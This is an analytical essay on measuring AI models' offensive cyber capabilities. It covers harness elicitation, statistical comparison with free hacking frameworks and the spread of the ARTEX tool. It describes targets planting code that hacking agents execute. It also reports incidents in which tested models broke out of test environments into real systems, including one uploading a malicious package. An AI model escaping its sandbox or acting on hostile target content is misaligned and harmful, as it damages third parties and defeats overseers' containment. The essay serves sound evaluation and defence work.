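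Downloaded frameworks also pose a security risk, and an evaluator may not want to connect an unreleased model to software that criminals use and nobody has audited. *Cochise* runs the agent on a separate machine outside the target network, so the agent can't change its own code, settings or logs. A downloaded framework may have no such separation. An evaluator could instead add the framework's useful features to a harness with that separation. This is one reason to judge evaluators by their results rather than by which programs they ran.

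### Three demands on evaluators

Even someone who accepts the argument has to decide what to ask of evaluators. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Run the named public tools.** The evaluator has to test the model in particular frameworks, such as ARTEX and PentAGI.
- **Reach an equal result by any means.** The evaluator can use any harness that gets at least as much out of the model as the best free software does.
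- **Explain why the gap can't change the decision.** The evaluator can fall short of the free software if it shows that a better free harness wouldn't move the model across the threshold.

A requirement to run named tools is the easiest to enforce, because an outsider only has to check whether the evaluator ran them. It is also the easiest to meet badly, since an evaluator could run an outdated copy of a listed framework with half its tools missing, record a low score and still comply. The list might also leave out the harness that suits the model best.

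Requiring evaluators to match the free software's results is close to the EU code's duty to match relevant attackers. Evaluators could use better software, but they would need a fair estimate of what the free software can do.

The demand for an explanation resembles a recommendation in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). If an attacker could put more effort or resources into improving the system than the evaluators did, the evaluators should account for that gap when they interpret the results. For hacking tests, the draft suggests estimating how much further elicitation could add after release, and raising the estimate if existing harnesses don't suit the new model. Goemans and colleagues propose setting thresholds conservatively, so that a moderate real-world improvement doesn't make the model dangerous.

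The danger is that evaluators would excuse their own weak testing. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including that elicitation was adequate. It also argues that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well. Outsiders often have little to check. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers, the entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud mention no elicitation methods for the models it covered.

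### When the demands give different verdicts

The table shows five invented evaluations with a threshold of 50%. The "best free result" is what an outside team later gets from the same model on the same tasks with the same budget. The "allowance" is the most a better free harness could add, according to evidence the evaluator had when it published.

| Case | Evaluator's score | Best free result | Allowance | Ran the named tools | Equal result | Explained the gap |
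|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 40% | 5 points | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | 30% | 55% | None given | Yes | No | No |
| C | 12% | 20% | 20 points | No | No | Yes |
| D | 40% | 48% | 20 points | No | No | No |
| E | 70% | 85% | Not needed | No | No | Yes |

The evaluator in case B makes the most dangerous mistake. It ran every framework on the list, but an ordinary coding agent that wasn't on the list got 55%. The developer would release the model without the extra safeguards, even though the test would have satisfied a rule that only named tools.

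In case A, the same rule would reject a good evaluation. The private harness did slightly better than any free one, and the score stays below 50% even with 5 points added.

Demanding an equal result would be wasteful in case C. The evaluator's harness is clearly worse than the free software, but the model is so far below the threshold that a better harness wouldn't change the conclusion. In case E, the developer will add the safeguards anyway. But the gap would matter if the developer planned stronger safeguards for models above 80%, because the model reaches 85% with the free software.

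In case D, the model turns out to be below the threshold even in the best free harness, so by that measure it could have been released without the safeguards. The evaluator couldn't know this at the time, because 40% plus a 20-point allowance is 60%. The evaluator could have improved its harness, found evidence for a smaller allowance, or accepted safeguards that later proved unnecessary.

The argument most directly supports requiring an explanation, since the question is whether *S* + *g* is below *T*. But evaluators would need evidence about *g* to answer it, and getting that evidence usually means comparing harnesses anyway. Requiring an equal result therefore seems the better default, with an exception for evaluators who can show that their gap is harmless. Named frameworks are still useful examples of what to compare with.

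### Why matching isn't enough

Two harnesses with equal scores may solve different tasks. If the evaluator's harness and a free framework each solve 8 of 20 tasks (40%), but only 5 of those are the same, an attacker who uses both can solve 11 (55%). The attacker has to pay for two runs, but at $10 a run that isn't much of an obstacle.

When two harnesses match at a small token budget, the test can also miss what both could do with a larger one. AISI has a practice network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. No model it tested could complete the network with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who compared two harnesses at 10 million tokens would probably have seen both fail and called them equal.

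Attackers can also improve a harness or a model after they get it. Wei and colleagues measured how much improvement was possible with a small, fixed amount of compute. Their imagined attacker had eight hours, costing less than $36, on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The attacker got no help from a stronger model, outside data or human experts.

Wei and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, in an existing free harness called NYU CTF Agent. For the main comparison, they used InterCode, a set of CTFs from a competition for high-school students. They removed 10 tasks that were impossible to solve, used 54 for development and kept 36 for the final test. With up to 20 rounds of interaction, the unimproved agent solved a test task in a single attempt 58% of the time.

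They tried five kinds of improvement:

| Method | What the attacker changes | When the compute is used | What fits in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Starts again after a failure | During the attack | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds, or 5 of 50 rounds |
| Longer attempts | Allows more rounds of interaction | During the attack | Gains in a single attempt stopped at 40 rounds, for about 2.5 GPU-hours |
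| Prompt refinement | Has the model study a failure and revise the task prompt | During the attack | Up to 15 revisions |
| Self-training | Trains the model on its own successful attempts | Mostly before the attack | About 7 GPU-hours, including the final test |
| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign its own harness | Mostly before the attack | About 2 GPU-hours per redesign |

Within the budget, the best method was prompt refinement, which raised performance by more than 40% relative to the baseline. This implies the agent solved at least 81% of the test tasks. Prompt refinement needed only one extra call to the model after each failure, and it found solutions in fewer attempts than starting again.

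Part of this gain comes from counting attempts differently. The 58% is a pass@1 score, while the improved figure for prompt refinement is a form of pass@*k*. Wei and colleagues estimated pass@*k* for ordinary repeated attempts by running each task *k*<sub>0</sub> = 12 times. If *c* of those runs succeed, the chance that a random selection of *k* runs contains at least one success is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{k_0 - c}{k}}{\binom{k_0}{k}}.$$

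A task that the agent solved in 3 of 12 runs has a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@4 of about 75%. An evaluator who already reports pass@*k* would therefore have found some of the improvement, but not the extra gain from prompt refinement, because ordinary repeated attempts don't use the results of earlier ones.

Five rounds of self-training on only 33 successful attempts from the development tasks improved the model's performance on the test tasks. After ten rounds, its single-attempt score on the development tasks was higher still, but its solutions were less varied and it gained less from repeated attempts. Workflow refinement also helped, even though the same model redesigned the harness and used it. Results fluctuated from one redesign to the next.

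These results matter for free frameworks because an attacker could download one and then improve it. The model itself can help with the improvements, so even an attacker without much expertise might do better than the public version allows. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because success is usually obvious. For example, retrieving a hidden string or logging in to a server shows that an attempt worked and is worth learning from.

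The attacker has less freedom when failures have lasting effects, such as a locked account. Wei and colleagues assumed that the attacker gets only one attempt in these cases, but can still make that attempt longer or prepare in advance. Preparation takes up most of a small budget, and the gains were smaller. Real targets probably fall between this case and one where failures have no lasting effects. A single company may notice repeated failures, but the Cairn operator who went after online shops had more than 1,200 targets to try.

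The 40% figure shouldn't be applied to current models because it comes from one fairly weak model and 36 easy tasks, each worth almost 3 percentage points. A leading model would have little room to improve on these tasks but could gain more on hard ones. Wei and colleagues also tested repeated and longer attempts on Cybench and a larger university CTF set, and again found that the gains shrank as the number and length of attempts increased.

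They ask evaluators at least to increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and to show that it has. They reviewed three official assessments, which covered OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1. All three used repeated attempts, but only the o1 assessment, by the British and American institutes, also varied the length of attempts. None included prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement.

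Even this study leaves out much of what a determined attacker could do. An expert could read the failed transcripts and fix the harness by hand. Goemans and colleagues note that a state might train a model on a private database of vulnerabilities that evaluators can't access.

### Those who aim for the upper limit

Some evaluators would therefore consider the public baseline too low a target. AISI's elicitation protocol says that finding dangerous capabilities requires testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". In joint work, AISI and Irregular likewise conclude that policymakers need accurate estimates of a model's ceiling rather than its score at one fixed budget.

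The case for this is strong when a mistake is irreversible or the relevant attacker is a state. A model's failure in PentAGI is a poor reason to release its weights if a few weeks of fine-tuning could make it succeed. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving prompts, harnesses and training until gains are small and no known method would predictably add much.

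Evaluators may be unable to reach a model's performance ceiling. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of roughly 4.6 doublings. If the trend continued, reaching 50% would take about 3.7 more doublings, or roughly 650 million tokens per attempt, which would cost around $130 at AISI's average rate.

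A criminal could spend $130 attacking a valuable target, and VAPOR PANDA used twice as many tokens just to plan one intrusion. An evaluator with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each would need $130,000 to test a single harness at that price. It still wouldn't know whether the trend continued at higher spending, so at some point it has to estimate.

AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of skill, knowledge and computing power. That seems a good way to combine the two aims. An evaluator could report what a beginner gets with free software, what a capable criminal gets with more compute and a few improvements, and an estimate of what a state could get. The public baseline would then be the lowest of several results, and even an evaluator aiming for the upper limit would have no reason to accept less than it.

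### Those who measure only added risk

Others would ask how much the new model adds to what attackers already have. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines cover only this additional risk, usually called marginal risk, and recommend that developers consider existing models and other tools available to attackers. Princeton's CITP, in its response, also recommends assessing the marginal risk of releasing a model by comparing it with less capable models and open ones.

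This is a sensible way to decide about a release. If attackers can already break into the same systems with an older model, withholding the new one may protect almost nobody while depriving defenders of a useful tool. CITP argues that many of the most effective defences belong at the places attackers target. Money spent on securing them might do more good than another month of testing.

But measuring added risk also requires good elicitation, since a weak harness can hide what the new model adds. The American draft calculates that if a model takes over work that fills 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker can make 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many attempts. Suppose an old model in a free framework already provides this much help, and the new model would automate 50% of the work in the same framework. The attacker could then make 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 times as many attempts with the new model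 as with the old one, but an evaluator whose weak harness shows only 20% automation would measure no increase.

The draft warns that real effects won't be this simple, since the extra targets may be harder, or cheaper attacks may attract more criminals. It also tells evaluators to maximise the model's performance with better prompts, harnesses and fine-tuning, so it doesn't present marginal risk as an alternative to elicitation.

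A subtler objection is that a framework brings knowledge of its own. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help partly because it makes it harder to tell whether the model or the other source created the risk. They were concerned with legal responsibility, where this distinction can matter a great deal. For a release decision, an evaluator can often separate the model's contribution from the framework's by also running the framework without a model. Leaving the framework out would instead measure what the model can do without help that every attacker can get.

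Better harnesses can't settle whether safeguards should depend on a model's total danger or only on the risk it adds. Suppose the threshold for safeguards is 50%, and in the same free framework the old model scores 60% and the new one 62%. Someone who cares about total danger would want safeguards on the new model, while someone who cares only about added risk would see little reason for them. This disagreement would surface only if evaluators tested the new model in the framework. If they had used a weaker harness in which it scored 35%, both people would have agreed to release it without safeguards, based on a score that understated what attackers could do with it.

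## How can an evaluator check that its own set-up is strong enough?

An evaluator can estimate *g*, the most that a better free harness could add to its score, by running the same model in its own harness and in several free ones. The comparison has six steps:

1. Write down criteria for choosing free tools, and pick a few candidates before seeing any scores.
2. Save an exact copy of each candidate.
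3. Give every harness the same model, settings, tasks and budget.
4. Run every harness several times on every task, and rebuild the target before each run.
5. Record which tasks each run solved and why the others failed.
6. Take the highest solve rate among the candidates as the public baseline, and subtract the evaluator's own solve rate to get the shortfall.

If *C* is the set of candidates and *e* is the evaluator's harness, the shortfall is

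$$D = \max_{h \in C} S(M, h) - S(M, e).$$

It is negative if the evaluator's harness beats all the candidates.

### Choosing the tools and fixing their versions

At least one candidate should be a plain coding agent, because Codex did well on the XBOW tasks. The others should include tools that attackers are known to use, most obviously ARTEX. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), researchers found 8,427 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet between 1 June and 24 November 2026, far more than for any similar framework. That count includes many consoles that belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, and it includes a console twice if it moved to a new address.

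Tools should also be chosen for good results with a similar model on similar tasks, because a popular tool may not get the most out of a model. For a small model, the list should also include a tool with a lot of built-in attack knowledge, such as PentestChain. The FBI also mentions a commercial edition of ARTEX, which doesn't count towards the public baseline because it isn't free. An evaluator concerned about attackers with some money would still have to allow for it.

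A tool's name is not enough to identify what the evaluator tested, because one tool can have many versions. The Hacker News reports that the security company ReversingLabs analysed 184 builds of ARTEX from 11 modified versions. Tools can also become unavailable, so an evaluator that didn't keep a private copy might be unable to repeat its test. ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it, although independent copies remain, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

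A version number isn't a reliable record either. Developers often distribute software as container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. An image usually has a tag, such as "latest" or a version number, which the publisher can move to a different image. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) describes how somebody used a publisher's login in April 2026 to point five existing tags of the security scanner KICS at malicious images. The malicious versions still scanned normally but also sent the results to the attacker. An evaluator should instead record the image's digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, because the digest changes if anything in the image does.

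### Keeping the comparison fair

The model's settings need the same care. Dhakal and colleagues fixed GPT-5's reasoning effort at medium in all three plain agents, and they ask future researchers to report the exact model, its settings and the date of access. The date matters because a company can update a hosted model without changing its name.

An equal spending limit may not make budgets equal, since some agents stop long before they reach it. An attacker would restart such an agent. The fairest rule is probably to use each harness's leftover budget for new attempts and count a task as solved if any attempt within the budget succeeds. A token limit is also easier to reproduce than a dollar limit. In the GPT-5.2 runs, Dhakal and colleagues enforced their dollar cap with an estimated price and had to recalculate the costs afterwards.

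One run can also affect the next. For example, an agent might leave behind a web shell that lets the next agent in without any hacking. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues destroyed and rebuilt each target before every run. Dhakal and colleagues hid the host computer and the container controls from the agents so that they couldn't fetch the hidden string without attacking the target.

The tasks should cover several kinds of target because results on one kind may not carry over to another. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student pilot by Ho at Stanford, tested four models in Codex on a business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. On the website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 known weaknesses and Claude Haiku found 7. Their ranking reversed at the plant, where GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found only 2 of 10 and Claude Haiku found 8. Each model had only one run per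 target, so luck may explain some of the difference.

### How precise is the shortfall?

Both harnesses attempt the same tasks, so each task has one of four outcomes:

| | Evaluator's harness solves it | Evaluator's harness fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Free harness solves it** | Both solve it | Only the free harness solves it: *b* tasks |
| **Free harness fails** | Only the evaluator's solves it: *c* tasks | Neither solves it |

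Only *b* and *c* affect the gap. With *n* tasks, the shortfall is *D* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and the share of tasks on which the harnesses disagree is *q* = (*b* + *c*)/*n*. An approximate 95% interval for the shortfall is

$$D \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q - D^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose there are 104 tasks, the free harness leads by 5.2 points, and the two disagree on 20% of the tasks. That means roughly 13 tasks that only the free harness solved and 8 that only the evaluator's solved. The interval is

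$$0.052 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 - 0.052^2}{104}} \approx 0.052 \pm 0.085,$$

or about −3 to +14 points. The evaluator's harness could be slightly better than the free one or much worse.

Dhakal and colleagues found the same 5.2-point gap between PentestGPT V2's published score and plain Codex's. Neither side published a task-by-task comparison, so the 20% disagreement rate is an assumption, but a realistic one. Dhakal and colleagues compared the first passes of Codex and OpenCode with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which two harnesses disagree and gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as lopsided. Codex led by 13 tasks, with a *p*-value of 0.015, which fits a split of 19 to 6, or disagreement on 24% of the tasks. For a split of 13 to 8, the *p*-value would be about 0.38, which is no evidence of a difference.

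That result does not show that "our harness matches the best free tool", because the test was too small to rule out a large gap. To support that claim, the evaluator needs to choose in advance the largest gap it would accept, and then show that the whole interval lies below it. The table shows how far below the free tool the evaluator's harness could still be if the two got the same score and disagreed on 20% of the tasks.

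| Number of tasks | Possible shortfall at equal scores |
|---|---|
| 40 | 13.9 points |
| 104 | 8.6 points |
| 200 | 6.2 points |
| 307 | 5.0 points |
| 854 | 3.0 points |

A test on 40 tasks, the size of the Cybench set in the government institutes' joint exercise, provides very little evidence that an evaluator's set-up matches a free framework. Few public hacking benchmarks have enough tasks to show that two set-ups score within 3 points of each other.

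An evaluator who only has to show that the gap is harmless can often accept a larger margin. If the threshold is 50%, a shortfall of 14 points wouldn't matter for a model that scores 30%, because the total would be only 44%. For a model that scores 40%, the total would be 54%, so the evaluator would need more data or a better harness.

Repeating runs is often the cheapest way to get more data. Two passes of Codex with the same model disagreed on 22 of the 104 XBOW tasks, or 21%, so two harnesses could disagree on 20% of tasks by chance alone. After several runs, the evaluator can calculate each harness's success rate on each task and take the difference. If *D* is the mean of these differences across *n* tasks and *s* is their standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval is *D* ± 1.96*s*/√*n*.

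If the disagreement is due entirely to chance, running each harness five times reduces the uncertainty at equal scores from 8.6 points to 3.8. If each harness reliably solves tasks that the other can't, repeating the runs won't help and the evaluator needs more tasks. Most cases will fall in between, and even two or three runs should give some idea of which explanation is closer.

### Why the best of many tools looks too good

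The results of Yu and colleagues give an idea of how much luck could inflate the highest of several scores. On their subset of 50 targets, five free frameworks running Gemini 3 Pro without the knowledge base exploited 66%, 58%, 58%, 54% and 48% of the vulnerabilities. The highest score, from HexStrike AI, was about 9 percentage points above the average of about 57%.

If all five were equally good and their results varied from run to run as much as Codex's did on XBOW, each score would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the highest of the five would average about 62%. More than half of HexStrike's 9-point lead over the average could therefore be luck. HexStrike also came first with the knowledge base, so it may really have been the strongest in this set-up, but its score without the knowledge base is probably still somewhat too high.

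Rerunning the best-scoring tool on the same tasks corrects for a lucky run, but the tool may still score well because it happens to have good templates for those targets. To correct for both kinds of luck, the evaluator needs to test the tool on held-out tasks, which nobody has used to choose or improve a tool.

For example, an evaluator could randomly split 104 tasks into 40 for choosing the best free tool and 64 for comparing that tool with its own harness. Suppose three free tools solve 24, 22 and 19 of the 40 tasks. The evaluator chooses the first, which solved 60%. On the 64 held-out tasks, that tool solves 35 (55%) and the evaluator's harness solves 32 (50%), so the harness falls about 5 points short of the public baseline. Using the 60% as the baseline would have overstated the shortfall as 10 points.

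But 64 tasks give a less precise answer, with an uncertainty of about 11 points if the harnesses disagree on 20% of the tasks. The evaluator can make better use of the data by choosing a tool on one half of the tasks and measuring it on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results.

Choosing a free tool that scored well by luck makes the evaluator's harness look worse than it is, which mainly creates extra work. It is more dangerous if the evaluator has spent months improving its harness on the same tasks, because its own score will then be too high and the shortfall will look too small. The staff who develop the harness therefore must not see the held-out tasks either.

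### Tasks that the model already knows

Many public tasks have published solutions, which may be in a model's training data. This raises the scores of all harnesses and can hide the difference between them. Suppose the model has memorized the solutions to 60 of 104 tasks and solves those 60 in any harness. If it solves five more tasks with the free tool than with the evaluator's harness, the shortfall is 4.8 percentage points over the whole set but 11.4 points over the 44 tasks it hasn't memorized. The 4.8-point figure would be a poor guide to the shortfall on an unfamiliar network.

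A fresh hidden string doesn't stop a model from solving a public target from memory, as the XBOW study showed. Dhakal and colleagues suggest using unpublished targets, or changing public ones without removing the weakness. For instance, an evaluator could rename a website's pages and parameters and move the vulnerable function elsewhere. If the score falls sharply on the changed version, the model was probably relying on memory.

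Free tools can also contain information about the test's targets, especially when the targets come from public collections, as they did in the work of Yu and colleagues. Attackers can use ready-made attack templates against real systems with the same flaws, so removing the templates would make the baseline too low. But if a template library covers nearly every target in a benchmark and a much smaller share of what attackers find on real networks, the baseline will be too high. Reporting separate results for targets with and without a matching template would show how much the templates affect the score.

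### What the failures mean

Two harnesses can fail the same task for reasons that need completely different remedies. The evaluator has to read at least some of the transcripts to tell these reasons apart:

| What the transcript shows | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines to continue | Refusal | Test a version with fewer safeguards |
| Programs are missing, time out or reject valid requests | Crashed or badly connected tool | Repair it and run the task again |
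| The agent is still making progress when it stops | Exhausted budget | Raise the limit for that task |
| The target no longer responds | Broken target | Restart it and run the task again |
| The tools work and the agent has budget left, but it misses the flaw or can't exploit it | Missing skill | Try better planning, more knowledge or training |

Only the result in the last row is good evidence that the model lacks the ability, and even then a better harness might help. Telling the agent which vulnerability to attack, as Yu and colleagues did, shows whether it had trouble finding the vulnerability or exploiting it.

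Evaluators can easily overlook a broken target because the agent may have broken it during the test. Ho checked every 20 seconds whether the target still worked for an ordinary user. In the run with Claude Haiku, the website failed about a third of these checks. Without the checks, an evaluator could mistake an unavailable website for one that the model couldn't hack.

The cost of each attempt can help an evaluator identify failures caused by the budget. When Dhakal and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in Codex with a limit of $5 per task, successful attempts cost an average of $0.44 and failed ones $3.47. That average implies that at least 7 of the 16 failures over two passes cost more than $2.50. These are the failures worth retrying with a higher limit. A higher limit may make no difference, though, because the joint exercise found that some agents spend their whole budget repeating a bad plan.

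An evaluator can also classify the failures to estimate a range for the score. Suppose a model solves 70 of 104 tasks. Of the 34 failures, 6 are refusals, 5 come from crashed tools, 9 from running out of budget and 14 from missing skill. The score is 67%, but it could be as high as 78% without the refusals and crashes, and 87% if the model also solved the other 9 with a larger budget. An evaluator who can't fix these problems should publish the range with the score.

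The best transcripts to start with are from tasks that the model solved only with the free tool, because the model alone can't explain why it failed in the evaluator's harness. If it solves the task there on a second attempt, the first failure was probably bad luck. If it keeps failing, comparing the transcripts from the two harnesses should show what the free tool did differently.

### Security flaws in the frameworks

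Running these tools is risky partly because a target can attack the agent through the material the agent reads from it. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) points out that a hacking agent takes input from a system that an opponent may control and turns the model's output directly into commands.

CAI had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-67511, in a function that logs in to other machines. The function made some inputs safe but not the username, address or port, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-67511* (2025). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-302* (2026) explains that a target could leave fake login details for the agent to find. When the agent used them, the attacker's commands would run on the computer hosting CAI. GCVE's *Cybersecurity Ai* lists the severity as 9.7 out of 10. The flaw affected versions up to 0.5.9, and no fix existed when the record appeared on 10 December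 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-67511* (2025) links to a change in CAI's code that may be the fix, so an evaluator should check whether its copy includes it.

ARTEX has similar weaknesses. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) describes tests by the security company NebuSec, which built decoy web services and pointed unmodified copies of ARTEX at them. In 33 of 36 runs on the first six decoys, ARTEX ran code that NebuSec had planted. The code had full control of the container, which also held the operator's passwords and keys. NebuSec chose the scenarios, so the result doesn't measure how often a typical target could do this.

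The agents ignored all eight prompts that directly told them to run something, although they downloaded seven of the files. But they were tricked during ordinary work, such as loading a backup or installing a helper program. Refusing suspicious instructions is therefore not enough to protect the machine an agent runs on.

The Danish consultancy Baldur Security also got ARTEX to run planted code, in a single documented run with GLM-5.3. Its researchers led ARTEX to attack its own machine by giving it a web address that pointed to that machine. Landymore (2026), in *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That’s Terrorizing the World Right Now*, writes that ARTEX isn't sandboxed from the rest of the computer. This seems to overstate the result, since The Hacker News notes that neither team showed a way out of the container.

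An agent can leak secrets without an attacker's help. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an ARTEX agent that built a program to steal credentials and tested it on its own machine. The program published the agent's GPT-5.4 key and database password. If that happened during an evaluation, a leaked key might give strangers access to an unreleased model.

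The copy of the framework may also be malicious. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reported in late November that one copy of ARTEX contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever planted it. Recording the digest wouldn't protect an evaluator who had downloaded that copy, because a digest shows only that the software hasn't changed since the digest was recorded. The original developer withdrew ARTEX in October, so an evaluator may not have an official copy for comparison. The evaluator would have to review the code, build the program from that code and still treat the result as untrusted.

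### Models that left their test environments

The model being tested can also cause harm outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discusses four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

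Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI's agents escaped even though their network was restricted. According to the security company Tracebit, they found a new way to run code on an Artifactory server, which stores software packages, and got out through it.

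These cases need different protections. Blocking internet access, and checking that the block worked, would have prevented Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that was probably meant to supply them with software, so every service an agent can reach is a possible way out. Telling a model that it is in a simulation protects nobody, and if the statement is false, it may make the model less careful.

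The framework can't be relied on to keep the agent within bounds either. A code review by Café Security Research, which The Hacker News summarises, found that ARTEX skips the approval step for every agent. It also applies its limits on permitted targets only to its own records, not to the commands that agents run. The restrictions have to come from the network and the machine:

| Requirement | Problem it addresses |
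|---|---|
| Run each framework on a separate, disposable machine with no other data | Targets that attack the agent, and backdoors in the framework |
| Block all network traffic except to the target and the model | Attacks on outside systems |
| Supply software and documents from read-only local copies | Escape through a package server |
| Keep the key for the model on another machine, with a spending limit | Leaked or stolen keys |
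| Try to reach the internet from inside before each test | Configuration errors |
| Watch the traffic and have a way to stop the run at once | Escapes that nobody anticipated |

Commercial sandboxes can provide some of this, but they need checking too. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) describes a flaw in a Docker product that isolates AI coding agents. A malicious update to an add-on could redirect a request and make the product send the developer's key to an attacker. The logs didn't show that the request contained the key. Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November. Tracebit, which sells decoys, recommends planting fake credentials that trigger an alert when an agent uses them. This could reveal an escape that other measures had missed, though only after it had begun.

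Because isolation can lower scores, all harnesses in the comparison should work under the same restrictions. But a free framework that depends on web searches may still lose more than the evaluator's harness, which would make the evaluator's shortfall look too small. The evaluator can check which online resources each framework tries to use and provide local copies of them.

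## How long does a test result hold once new tools appear?

A model's hacking score can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because someone may publish a better framework the week after the test. ARTEX is the best-documented case of how fast such a tool can spread, but it provides little evidence of how much a new tool adds to a model's score.

### ARTEX from release to withdrawal

A developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* dates the release to late July, while Greig (2026) dates it to August in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*.

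Attackers began using ARTEX about three weeks after its release, but the public did not hear of the misuse until about week ten. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found that one attacker had left ARTEX files open to the public in mid-August. CrowdStrike published its report on that attacker on 7 October, according to TechRadar.

The developer had already written ScopeSentry, a widely used program for finding and scanning an organisation's systems, and ARTEX added AI agents to it. ARTEX's stated purpose was authorised testing within agreed limits. On 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report, the developer denied any responsibility for the attacks, removed the code and said the project would become closed source.

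An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. According to The Hacker News, it had nearly 18,500 stars by 24 November, roughly ten times the FBI's estimate for the original. The FBI says archived copies and a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, are also still in circulation. The original developer may have nothing to do with ARTEX PRO. In *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, Poireault (2026) counts it among the forks, which are copies that other people can change independently.

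### What the console counts measure

The FBI wrote that researchers had found over 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles by early November. Greig attributes this figure to Censys, but *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026), published on Censys's own website, gives 1,465. Censys edited that page on 9 November, so the FBI may have seen a later count or used another source.

About 650 of the 1,465 were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which left roughly 815 that looked like separate installations.

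The much larger figure of 8,427 comes from crawl data that the company Validin collected between 1 June and 24 November. The Hacker News credits "researchers tracking the framework" and links to the security company Intezer, so Intezer seems to be the original source. The researchers recognised ARTEX by the icon its console shows in a browser tab, which renamed and translated copies keep.

Censys counted the consoles visible at about one time, whereas the 8,427 includes every address where a console appeared over almost six months. Half the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less. Someone who moved a console to a new address every eight days would have added about six to the total between the withdrawal and the end of the data. The roughly 4,200 consoles online in the final week are a better guide to current use, and are still nearly three times Censys's count from early November,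 though the methods differ. The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre reported slower growth for a broader category, saying in November that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had "almost doubled" since October, according to The Hacker News.

A console is only the web page from which someone controls ARTEX, and that person may be a researcher, a professional tester or someone who installed it out of curiosity. One attacker may also run several consoles, but a single operator can attack many targets, as the Cairn campaign against online shops showed. The count misses consoles that their owners have hidden from the internet, so Censys thinks the true total is probably higher. TechRadar's article first calls around 1,500 of the installations malicious, but later reports Censys's warning that not all of them were.

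Censys found that 155 of the 1,465 machines also ran something else it classes as a threat. This isn't a count of attackers either, because the category includes ScopeSentry and other AI frameworks that legitimate testers use. CyberStrikeAI alone was on 70 of the machines.

Victim counts need similar care. The FBI wrote that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts, but Microsoft says this is the number of accounts the agents tried to sign in to, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

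### What withdrawing a framework achieves

CyberStrikeAI stayed openly available for longer. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought it in late September 2026, months after Team Cymru had linked the tool to the targeting of firewalls. On 26 November, ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version, saying that attackers were using such tools to strike at a speed and scale that had been unimaginable until recently. Verified enterprises can still get a closed edition with more advanced features. Checking customers is a reasonable way to keep the tool for defenders, but ThreatBook also has a commercial interest in removing a free alternative to its own product.

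The Hacker News found that the project already had more than 1,300 forks and that independent copies remain accessible. Many forks are never used after they are made, but each contains the code as it stood when it was copied, and a single working copy is enough for others to download the code.

The number of new ARTEX consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal. About 90% of consoles (7,596 of 8,427) first appeared after 8 October. The Hacker News writes that the withdrawal was meant to slow ARTEX down and that "the opposite happened". The withdrawal didn't stop the spread, but the timing alone doesn't establish that it caused the increase. CrowdStrike had drawn attention to ARTEX the day before the withdrawal, the English translation made it usable by far more people, and many of the new consoles may belong to researchers who had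 just read about it.

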